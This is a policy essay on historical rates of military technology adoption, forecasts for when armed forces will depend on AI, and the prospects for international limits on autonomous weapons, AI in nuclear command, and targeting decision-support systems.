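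Their evidence on electrically fired guns is also uneven. Britain's navy had them by the early 1870s, but their example for armies is an American machine gun of the 1950s. Most soldiers' guns worked well without electricity, so the late adoption of electric firing is weak evidence that armies were slow. The Prussian army had already used the electric telegraph to mobilise quickly in 1870.

The more convincing part of the theory is that a technology becomes much more useful once other things change around it. This happened with aircraft, even though the theory excludes them. British artillery spotting from the air needed lighter radios, new maps, a shared code and thousands of trained people before it worked well along the whole front.

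For AI, Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They expect those effects to come more from logistics, intelligence, communications and factory output than from autonomous weapons. They also think a large supply of ordinary AI engineers will matter more than a few star researchers.

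The Pentagon's many office users of AI fit Ding and Dafoe's prediction about breadth. Central Command's use of AI against Iran does not refute their prediction about timing, since they allow for important early uses. Russia, for example, jammed Japanese radio in 1904, long before armed forces had finished adopting electricity. But allowing for early uses also makes the forecast hard to disprove before the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that the wait for economic gains from new general-purpose technologies has become shorter.

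### Civilian pressure and promotion

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen studies Germany's fast armoured warfare, British air defence and the French army's defensive doctrine between the world wars. He argues that armed forces seldom change much by themselves, and that change comes when civilian leaders fear a foreign threat and intervene, often with help from an officer whose ideas are unpopular in his own service.

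Rosen (1994) argues in *Winning the Next War* that armed forces can change themselves. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* explains that, in his account, peacetime reformers need a "new theory of victory", which describes what the next war will look like and how to win it. Respected senior officers must then open a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new methods. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* labels Posen's theory top-down and Rosen's bottom-up, although Rosen's junior officers cannot succeed without the support of an admiral or general.

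British air defence fits Posen's theory well. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* describes Hugh Dowding, the first head of Fighter Command, as an unorthodox thinker who had run the RAF's research and development. Many RAF officers thought such work was a dead end, and the service passed him over for its top post. Tizard's scientific committee worked outside the RAF's internal disputes. In 1937, Inskip, a civilian minister, pressed for more fighters, overriding the RAF's preference for bombers.

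The RAF had started the process before Inskip, having already held its Biggin Hill trials and created Fighter Command in 1936. The Strategy Bridge says the RAF took nearly two decades to form a dedicated air-defence organisation, though it also mentions Air Defence of Great Britain, a command founded in 1925. That command also controlled bombers, so the delay was seven years if it counts as dedicated and eighteen if it does not.

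Carrier aviation is closer to Rosen's account. Moffett protected reformers, and the rule that only qualified aviators could command carriers gave ambitious officers a reason to fly. But Congress wrote that rule into law, so civilians helped create the promotion path. President Roosevelt's intervention in 1907 got the US Army to reconsider the Wrights, but an admiral's support mattered more to Hooper's reform of radio in the Atlantic Fleet in 1913. Neither theory explains much about the squared map and the clock code, which lieutenants worked out with gunners in the opening months of the First World War.

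The two accounts are easier to reconcile if each describes a different part of the process. Civilians could quickly order purchases or move money, but promotions determined whether the people who knew how to use the equipment stayed and gained authority.

Posen's theory predicts a rapid push for AI where political leaders fear a rival. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which gave a board the power to waive rules, was such a push. Rosen's theory suggests that the robotics careers called for in the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command are important. If the services open them in 2027 and an officer needs about 20 years to reach senior command, the first specialists will get there around 2047. The US Navy avoided most of a similar wait in the 1920s by letting older officers qualify as aviation observers. The services could likewise train experienced colonels and captains in AI, though a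 short course would have to teach them enough to judge when a system is wrong.

### Eighteen forecasts from the same history

The simplest forecast adds the historical intervals to a starting date for AI. Three dates are plausible: 2012, a common date for the deep-learning breakthrough; 2017, when Project Maven began; and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds six intervals to each.

| Historical interval | Years | From 2012 | From 2017 | From 2022 |
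|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, first British purchase (by 1910) to Le Hamel (1918) | 8 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| US naval radio, first test sets (1902) to Veracruz (1914) | 12 | 2024 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Aeroplane, first flight (1903) to Le Hamel (1918) | 15 | 2027 | 2032 | 2037 |
| US naval radio, Marconi's arrival in Britain (1896) to Veracruz (1914) | 18 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| US carriers, first ship in service (1922) to common fleet doctrine (1943) | 21 | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
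| Electricity, as Ding and Dafoe apply it to AI | about 40 | 2052 | 2057 | 2062 |

The forecasts range from 2020 to 2062. Changing the starting date moves each forecast by up to ten years, and changing the interval moves it by up to 32 years.

Matching similar events narrows the range of dates. The deep-learning breakthrough is most like an invention, so intervals that begin with an invention should be counted from 2012. The aeroplane interval then gives 2027, radio 2030 and electricity 2052. Maven's launch is closer to a first purchase, and counting the two purchase intervals from it gives 2025 and 2029. But even a single technology can give very different dates. Ding and Dafoe count 26 years from Hertz to the Royal Navy's radio network, which would put AI at 2038. They also report that Germany's air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938, 50 years after Hertz, which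 would put AI at 2062.

None of these dates is a prediction. The choice of Veracruz and Le Hamel to mark routine dependence is a judgement, and a different one would change two-thirds of the dates in the table. The First World War also forced armies to adopt aeroplanes much faster than they would have in peacetime. If the war had begun in 1920, the aeroplane's intervals would probably be longer, even though aeroplanes would have been no harder to use. AI could likewise become routine much sooner in a country at war than in one at peace.

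The table also treats AI as a single technology, although software that ranks targets and drones that choose them are at very different stages. One forecast has already failed, since no armed force depended on AI in 2020. The 2025 date is close to Maven's heavy use against Iran in early 2026, but the table has eighteen dates spread over four decades, so one was likely to fall near an important event.

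### Reasons to expect faster absorption

The US Navy took about four years to fit radio to all its ships, because each ship needed a transmitter, a receiver and an aerial. A military can give the same software to thousands of people at once. More than half of the Pentagon's workforce had tried GenAI.mil within ten months of its launch.

Software can also change equipment that a force already owns. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone. A version flown by an algorithm could look the same from outside. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes much less, so an armed force can use a model it could not have afforded to build.

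Companies have also done much of the early development of AI. When the US Army bought an airplane in 1909, few existed and the inventors had almost no other customers. AI companies have civilian customers who pay for improvements and find many of the faults. Horowitz compares this with railways, which spread quickly in the nineteenth century because businesses wanted to move goods. Armies could then use them to move troops.

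AI models improve quickly, as early aircraft did. In 1917 a fighter could be out of date before American factories were ready to build it. But a company can replace an AI model without rebuilding a factory, if there is enough computing capacity to run the new one.

### Reasons to expect slower absorption

A force can have all the equipment it needs and still use it badly. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) gives the example of Iraq, whose army in 1990 had modern tanks, drones and night-vision equipment. It performed far worse than one would expect from its weapons, partly because its maintenance, intelligence and night training were poor. Copying software would not have solved these problems.

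Morgan Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official, makes the most direct case for waiting in *The Case for Caution* (2025). He argues that companies succeed with AI where data are plentiful and a mistake wastes only time or money. In war, data are often missing and the enemy works hard to deceive sensors. In one test he mentions, US marines hid in a cardboard box and approached an autonomous system undetected. The test took place before 2023, so newer systems may do better. He also reports that most of the Pentagon's computer systems are old mainframes or separate service networks that cannot safely run advanced models.

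In December 2025, Plummer argued that an independent team should try to break any AI system before the military uses it to find and attack targets, and that the services should not reorganise around AI until the people operating it trust it. The next month Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", and soon afterwards Central Command used Claude against Iran. Commanders did not wait for the confidence Plummer wanted, but using a system in a war does not prove that it was reliable. Plummer is still right that a bad result does much more harm in combat than in an office.

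AI models may improve faster than militaries can test them. If testing a model for combat takes six months and a better one appears every three, the model will be two versions behind by the time it passes. Units will then have to choose between that model and a newer one that nobody has tested. The Pentagon's aim of adopting new models within 30 days favours the newer one.

The history of artillery spotting suggests a partial solution. British aeroplanes changed every year or so during the First World War, but the clock code could stay the same because it described where a shell had landed, whatever aircraft the observer was in. Commanders could similarly write rules about who must check a proposed target and what evidence they need, and keep those rules when the model changes. However, a staff officer may not notice that an updated model makes different mistakes, whereas a pilot could see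 that he had been given a different aeroplane.

### When the technology does the staff work

The best reason to doubt that AI will take as long to adopt as electricity did is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. Much of electricity's delay came from the changes people had to make around it, such as working out how to rearrange factories. AI can write the software that connects old databases, draft training material, fill in contract paperwork and compare hundreds of reports from a military exercise.

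Plummer agrees that AI will speed up administration, logistics and intelligence analysis, but calls these gains evolutionary. That may underrate them, since slow administration is one of the things that delay new equipment.

A simple calculation shows how much time AI could save. If a fraction *p* of a delay of *T* years consists of work that AI can do *s* times faster, the new delay is:

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

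The US Navy took 12 years to get from its first test radio sets to Veracruz. If AI could do the work that filled half of that time five times faster, the delay would fall to 7.2 years. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below six years, because the other half would remain.

Much of the Navy's delay came from that other half. By January 1909 it had a report showing that radio worked during gunfire, and faster report-writing would not have made Osterhaus willing to manoeuvre his ships by radio. AI would have helped more with the Army's artillery spotting after 1915, when the main problem was training thousands of people in the same procedures. Removing a rule can also save more time than automating the work it creates. Ukraine can now approve some unmanned systems in weeks instead of a year or more, mainly because it changed its procedures.

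AI might also help organisations remember what they learn. Lewis argues that knowledge about early aviation was more likely to last when a service had built it into its people, routines and tools than when a few advocates held it. Much of the Atlantic Fleet's skill with radio in 1912 depended on Hooper. An AI assistant with access to records of past exercises could preserve some of what an officer like him knows after he changes posts, if people had recorded it honestly.

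If AI can replace some engineers, Ding and Dafoe's prediction about civilian industry becomes less certain. A country with few specialists could buy a model to do some of the work it lacks people for. But the countries with the best models and the most computing power might speed up their own work even more and increase their lead.

### What naval aviation can teach

In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, recommends the US Navy's development of carriers as a model for military AI. He points out that American planners had seen Japan as their main rival in the Pacific since 1905, so they could test carriers against a particular enemy in a particular ocean. He suggests focusing AI experiments on a possible war with China in the same way, under realistic conditions and with systems that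 sometimes fail. He also attributes the Navy's success to Moffett's political skill, promotions for aviators and some luck.

Daniels contrasts this with Japan, but he is too harsh in saying that its navy undervalued the carrier and did not develop officers with aviation experience. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* judged the Japanese the most perceptive of the three carrier navies, and Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's fleet from 1939, had earlier captained a carrier. Japan's later failure to match American shipbuilding reflects its weaker industry more than a poor understanding of carriers.

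Daniels is more persuasive about the limits of the comparison. A carrier was a single, visible kind of ship that belonged to one service, and its success was easy to describe because it replaced the battleship. AI consists of many tools spread across all the services, and one that works in one setting may fail in another. The Navy set the requirements for its carriers and aircraft, whereas private companies lead AI development. When Daniels was writing, the Pentagon's main AI office worked at the policy level, though the services would have to build most military applications. Moffett's bureau had much more direct control over what the Navy bought and whom it trained.

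The advice to concentrate on one enemy also carries a risk. The US Navy prepared for war with Japan for decades but failed to work out beforehand how several carriers should fight together. A military that tests its AI only against an imagined Chinese attack could learn little that applies to the war it has to fight.

### The technologies that did not succeed

Aircraft and radio are a biased sample because they are famous for having succeeded. Measuring how long technologies took to become routine excludes those that never became routine.

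Plummer describes two examples. In the 1950s the US Army replaced its regiments with five "battle groups" per division, intended to fight on a nuclear battlefield. Nuclear weapons proved politically unusable on the battlefield, and the groups were too small for long conventional battles. By Plummer's account, the Army spent nearly a decade on the change and was less ready for other wars in the meantime. In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign its forces around Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles and robots. The technology did not mature, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme. Plummer puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars, although the usual estimate is a little under 20 billion.

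In both cases the Army reorganised before it knew the technology would work as planned. The US Navy made the opposite mistake with radio and had working sets for years before it built an organisation to use them. Someone who studied only radio would probably advise armed forces to reorganise for AI quickly, while someone who studied only Future Combat Systems would advise them to wait.

Leaving out unfinished and failed efforts creates the same bias. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent, and that the Soviet Union had tried for decades and failed. Omitting such countries makes carriers look quicker to absorb than they were. Isaacson and colleagues' proposed framework for predicting innovation has a similar weakness. It highlights foreign threats, senior supporters and open career paths, but they derived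 it from three successful cases, so nobody can tell whether failed reforms had the same advantages. They acknowledge that it needs more testing.

The bias can also work the other way. Historians write about aircraft and radio partly because officers argued over them for so long. Other armed forces adopted the searchlight soon after the French used it in 1870, and few people now study how they did it. A searchlight let gunners do at night what they already did by day, so it threatened nobody's position. Many uses of AI may be like that. An analyst given a faster way to sort images can start using it within weeks, while a plan to replace crewed aircraft with swarms of drones could end up like the Army's battle groups.

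## How long states may have to agree limits on military AI

On 21 November 2026, diplomats in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Around 100 governments wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

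The window for agreeing limits on air bombing lasted six to eight years and closed before anyone had dropped a bomb from an aeroplane in war. Military AI has more than one such window, because autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command, and decision-support systems differ in how clearly a treaty could define them, how well outsiders could check compliance, and how much armed forces already rely on them.

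### What makes a limit last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare attempts to limit weapons since ancient times. They argue that a limit succeeds when states both want it and can make it work. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, for example because it causes needless suffering or kills indiscriminately. Whether they can make it work depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can verify that others comply, and how many states must take part.

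Simple rules have done better than complicated ones. Scharre and Lamberth repeat the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "no gas" is a much easier rule to agree on than "some gas", which raises questions of how much, where and against whom. The 1923 draft rules on air bombing raised similar questions because they allowed some bombing.

Several past limits held without formal inspections because armies could see what their enemies did in battle and retaliate. Violations are harder to see with AI because two drones that look identical can run different software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways round the problem: intrusive inspections, limits on a system's physical features, limits on behaviour that others can observe, and controls on the computing hardware that AI needs. They consider a ban on all military AI infeasible, but think states could agree to limit particular uses.

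Their framework works better for sorting past cases than for predicting new ones. Military value is hard to measure separately from the outcome, because a state that gives up a weapon looks afterwards as if it never valued it much. Royse's argument about air bombing had the same weakness.

### The lasers that armies gave up

The best precedent for an early ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had campaigned against these weapons since the 1980s. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable one, and the US Army was developing its own. That October, states added the protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The US Army cancelled its laser the same month.

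The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or damage an enemy's optical equipment, even if they sometimes blinded people by accident. They could also keep lasers that only dazzle. The protocol forbids states to use blinding lasers or pass them to others, but it does not forbid making or owning them, and it does not provide for inspectors.

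In the 31 years since, nobody has documented an army systematically using such lasers in war. The lasers caused revulsion and offered few advantages, since a soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot him. The definition was also so narrow that armies gave up almost nothing they were already using.

Working prototypes helped the negotiators of the blinding laser ban describe exactly what they wanted to prohibit. Autonomous weapons are at a similar stage in 2026, because their components work and militaries do not yet depend on them much. However, they could be far more useful than blinding lasers, since a drone that can finish its mission on its own is much less vulnerable to jamming. The laser ban is therefore good evidence that states can act before a weapon spreads, but weak evidence that they will when the weapon is valuable.

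### What the Geneva conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

The experts agreed on a text in early September 2026, leaving the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November to decide what should follow (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee,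 proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

A majority backed the later deadline early in the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the wording:

| Date | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Evening of 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
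| Afternoon of 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| About 2.00 on 21 November | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3.30 on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. His account of the final hours, in which Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", agrees with the Reuters report, which also says that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well. The evidence that Russia was the last to object is fairly strong, but it is less clear which country asked for each earlier change.

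The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a deadline and a text to write, and they could still recommend that text as a binding protocol. But Russia or the United States can block that recommendation in 2028 as easily as it blocked the mandate in 2026.

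### Where the four largest powers stand

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its non-binding resolutions give a better idea of how opinion is divided. In the table, "not against" means a country voted yes, abstained or did not vote, and "yes or absent" means it was not on the published lists of countries that opposed or abstained.

| Resolution | For–against–abstained | United States | Russia | China | India |
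|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165–2–6 | Yes | No | Not against | Not against |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | No | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | No | Not against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | No | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | No | No | Not against | Not against |

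The 2024 count comes from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the 2025 counts from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the last count from Løvold. Published totals for 2025 differ slightly because states voted twice, first in committee and then in the General Assembly. The committee votes were 166–5–5 on military AI and 115–8–44 on nuclear command, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

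The United States changed its position most. In 2024 it supported the resolution on military AI, but a year later it said a similar text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". In Geneva it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia has opposed all five resolutions. It argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must consider states' defence interests.

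China and India have kept their options open. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. India voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature. Neither country voted against the 2026 text or blocked the decision in Geneva.

Voluntary agreements have also lost support. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's statement. A similar number endorsed a more detailed one in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at the summit in Spain signed its declaration, and the United States and China declined.

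The United States had also launched a political declaration in 2023, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. These states promised to test military AI, review whether it was lawful and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. China, Russia and India did not endorse it. Countries that do not want a treaty could still accept such promises, but the declaration included no way to check whether states kept them.

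### Three views on when to act

The UN and the ICRC want binding rules before armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons. In August 2026 they asked whether leaders had acted "when there was still a chance to set limits" (ICRC). The ICRC also writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons are "already a reality", so its case no longer rests on acting before they exist. France and Germany turned against a ban on air bombing once they had promising airships, which supports the warning that the chance to set limits can pass.

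Others think early rules are likely to misjudge a technology. Captain Crozier made this argument about balloons in 1899, and he was right that aircraft would become more accurate. A broad ban on weapons that fire without human intervention could cover a ship's automatic gun, which has only seconds to stop a missile. Autonomous weapons might also be better than frightened soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. But uncertainty is a better argument for a narrow rule, or one that states must review after some years, than for no rule.

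The United States and Russia make a separate argument that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Everyone agrees that the law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether a commander can obey it when the weapon chooses its target after launch. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but does not specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it.

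A third approach, which China took in 2018, is to limit use instead of possession. This suits AI because the software and parts of an autonomous drone also have civilian uses, so an inspector who found them in a factory would learn little. The laser protocol and the 1925 protocol on poison gas took the same approach. But a state can still train with the weapon, store thousands and break the rule on the first day of a war. Limits on use work best when the other side can see a violation and respond.

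### Autonomous weapons

The ICRC and the Pentagon define autonomous weapons in much the same way, and their definition is clear enough for most purposes. In 2022 China proposed a much narrower definition, and a ban only on weapons with all of five features: they kill, they operate without any human intervention, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed what people expect of them. A commander would hardly want such a weapon, so this ban would be easy to sign and would change little.

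The UN and ICRC have suggested a more useful limit, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). They want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and weapons that target people. The ban on targeting people is clearer, because predictability is a matter of degree. That ban would still allow missile defences and drones that attack radars or empty vehicles. Tanks are a harder case, because a drone that attacks one will usually kill its crew.

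Checking compliance would be hard. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot and install different software the next day. Behaviour in battle would offer some evidence. If one side jams every radio link in an area and drones without cables still search for and attack people, nobody can be controlling the drones. But one drone hitting one soldier proves little, because a pilot might have picked him out before the link failed.

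Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the weapon's control station would record what the operator saw and ordered. A program would reduce the record to a short code, called a hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The army would keep the record secret and send only the hash to an international body. If a government later complained about an attack, inspectors could ask for that one record and check it against the hash.

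This would reveal tampering without giving away every operation. It would not reveal an attack that an army did not record, and it could show only that somebody pressed a button, not that they had looked properly. It is still better than inspecting drones in a warehouse, because it covers how the army used them.

No armed force yet depends on autonomous weapons, but armed forces have growing reasons to want them. Guidance that takes over from the pilot has reportedly made drones far more likely to reach their targets, and jamming gives armies a reason to automate the earlier steps too. The United States plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027. Poland, which borders Russia and Belarus, was one of seven states that abstained on the 2025 resolution. Countries in its position may be the least willing to give up weapons that could make up for having fewer soldiers.

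The diplomatic timetable is slower than the military one. The blinding-laser protocol came into force two years and nine months after states adopted it. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect in about September 2031, almost four years after the planned opening of the American command.

It is therefore probably too late for a broad ban that includes the United States and Russia. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people may still be possible until about 2030. That date is a judgement based on two assumptions: that the technology will become reliable a little before then, and that whoever automates first will keep gaining an advantage in the war in Ukraine or another like it. Opponents of air bombing had only about two years between the French airship trials of 1905 and the French vote against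 renewing the ban.

Supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty without the main military powers, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 the General Assembly discussed it amid reports that several of its members planned to leave. Such a treaty might still discourage companies and shame some users. A new CCW protocol would have one advantage over the Hague ban of 1907, because the convention keeps states that have accepted a protocol bound towards one another even if a state that has not accepted it joins the war.

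### AI in nuclear command

States are closest to agreement on nuclear weapons, where failure would be worst. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

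The simpler of these promises is that a person, not a program, orders a launch. The broader one covers everything that informs that decision, including the software that analyses satellite images or judges whether a radar track is a missile. The American declaration of February 2023 contained the broader promise, but the United States dropped it from the revised version that November.

Human control could become a formality if the people in charge have bad information. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might leave a president about ten minutes to respond. If a program reported an attack with 98 per cent confidence, the president would still make the decision, but would have almost no time to question the figure. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted a false computer report of five American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An officer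 might find it harder to doubt a system that had been right for years and gave fluent explanations.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. Nine states voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Britain and France had made a similar promise three years earlier, so their votes probably reflect objections to this text, or to other countries setting rules for their arsenals, more than a wish to automate nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that backed the resolution, points out in its *First Committee Monitor* that the wording does not necessarily rule out putting AI into these systems.

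The countries most eager for rules have no nuclear weapons themselves. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports that 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons in early December 2026, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the limits on the UN General Assembly's resolution.

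States could not verify a promise about nuclear command by inspection, because no government would let a rival examine the system that controls its weapons. The rival might learn how to disable it. But a promise to let only humans decide on a launch needs less checking than most. A leader who breaks it risks a war he did not choose, so he has good reason to keep it whatever his rival does.

However, a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, usually known as Perimeter, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to initiate the launch. Fear of a first strike could lead a state to remove even those officers from the process.

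No state is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, so states still have time to agree limits on this use. They may have a decade or more, as long as leaders feel their forces would survive an attack. The time left to limit AI in warning and analysis is less certain. Nuclear powers already rely on computers for both, and outsiders might not notice when a program that sorted data began to recommend a response.

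### Decision-support systems

Governments have paid less attention to the use of AI they already depend on most. The new Geneva mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and wider discussion began only recently. The UN secretary-general published his first report on military AI in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). States met in Geneva for an informal exchange from 15 to 17 June 2026, which Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the first such gathering under UN auspices.

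A ban would be very hard to define, because the same system can do both military targeting and routine staff work. The language model that Central Command used to rank targets in Iran can also summarise a supply report, and a list of likely targets differs from a list of likely equipment faults mainly in what the staff do with it. Before 2017 few people could have described the systems well enough to ban them. By early 2026 Central Command was using them heavily in a war. States may never have had a chance to agree a ban, because the systems became valuable almost as soon as anyone could define them.

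Limits on how people use military AI are more practical. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Governments could agree what that means when software proposes the target: who must check it, what evidence that person must see besides the software's score, and how long the check should take.

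How much a rule on human review would slow bombing depends on how long each check must take. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that some officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds approving each target that a program had suggested, though the Israeli military disputed the magazine's account of how it used the program. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. If each check took half an hour, the same list would take 500 hours, or about 42 officers working twelve-hour shifts. A large headquarters could staff that, but checking the 5,000 targets a day that American staff could reportedly process would take more than 200 officers, and the rule would start to limit how fast the headquarters could bomb.

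Other states could not verify compliance with such a rule, because they would see the strike but not how the target was checked beforehand. The most a state could do is publish its procedures and investigate its own mistakes, so that courts, legislators and journalists could hold it to those procedures. This is weaker than arms control, but commanders also benefit, because careless checks waste bombs on the wrong targets. States can write national rules of this kind at any time, though the rules will be harder to introduce once staffs have shrunk to fit a faster process.

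### Agreements that would serve every side

The radio conventions lasted because each user benefited from orderly signals and could hear when somebody broke the rules. A ban on autonomous weapons, like one on bombers, gives states no similar benefit. The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches comes closer to providing one, although nobody could see a state break it.

Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft fit the pattern better. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships should behave near each other, after years of collisions and mock attacks. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement might require an uncrewed ship to keep a set distance from other vessels, show a recognised light or radio signal, and turn away if it lost contact with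 its operators.

Each side would benefit because neither wants a software fault to start a fight, and each could see whether the other's machines complied. The agreement would not require either side to give up a weapon or reveal its code. Like the radio rules, it would mostly stop applying once a war began, because armies would not want their drones to broadcast their presence.

States could also share what they learn about failures. If one navy found that a widely used navigation program mistook fishing boats for warships in heavy rain, it could warn others without revealing much about its own tactics. It would have a selfish reason to, because the next boat mistaken for a warship might be from its own country. But it would probably keep quiet about a fault it could exploit in an enemy's weapons.
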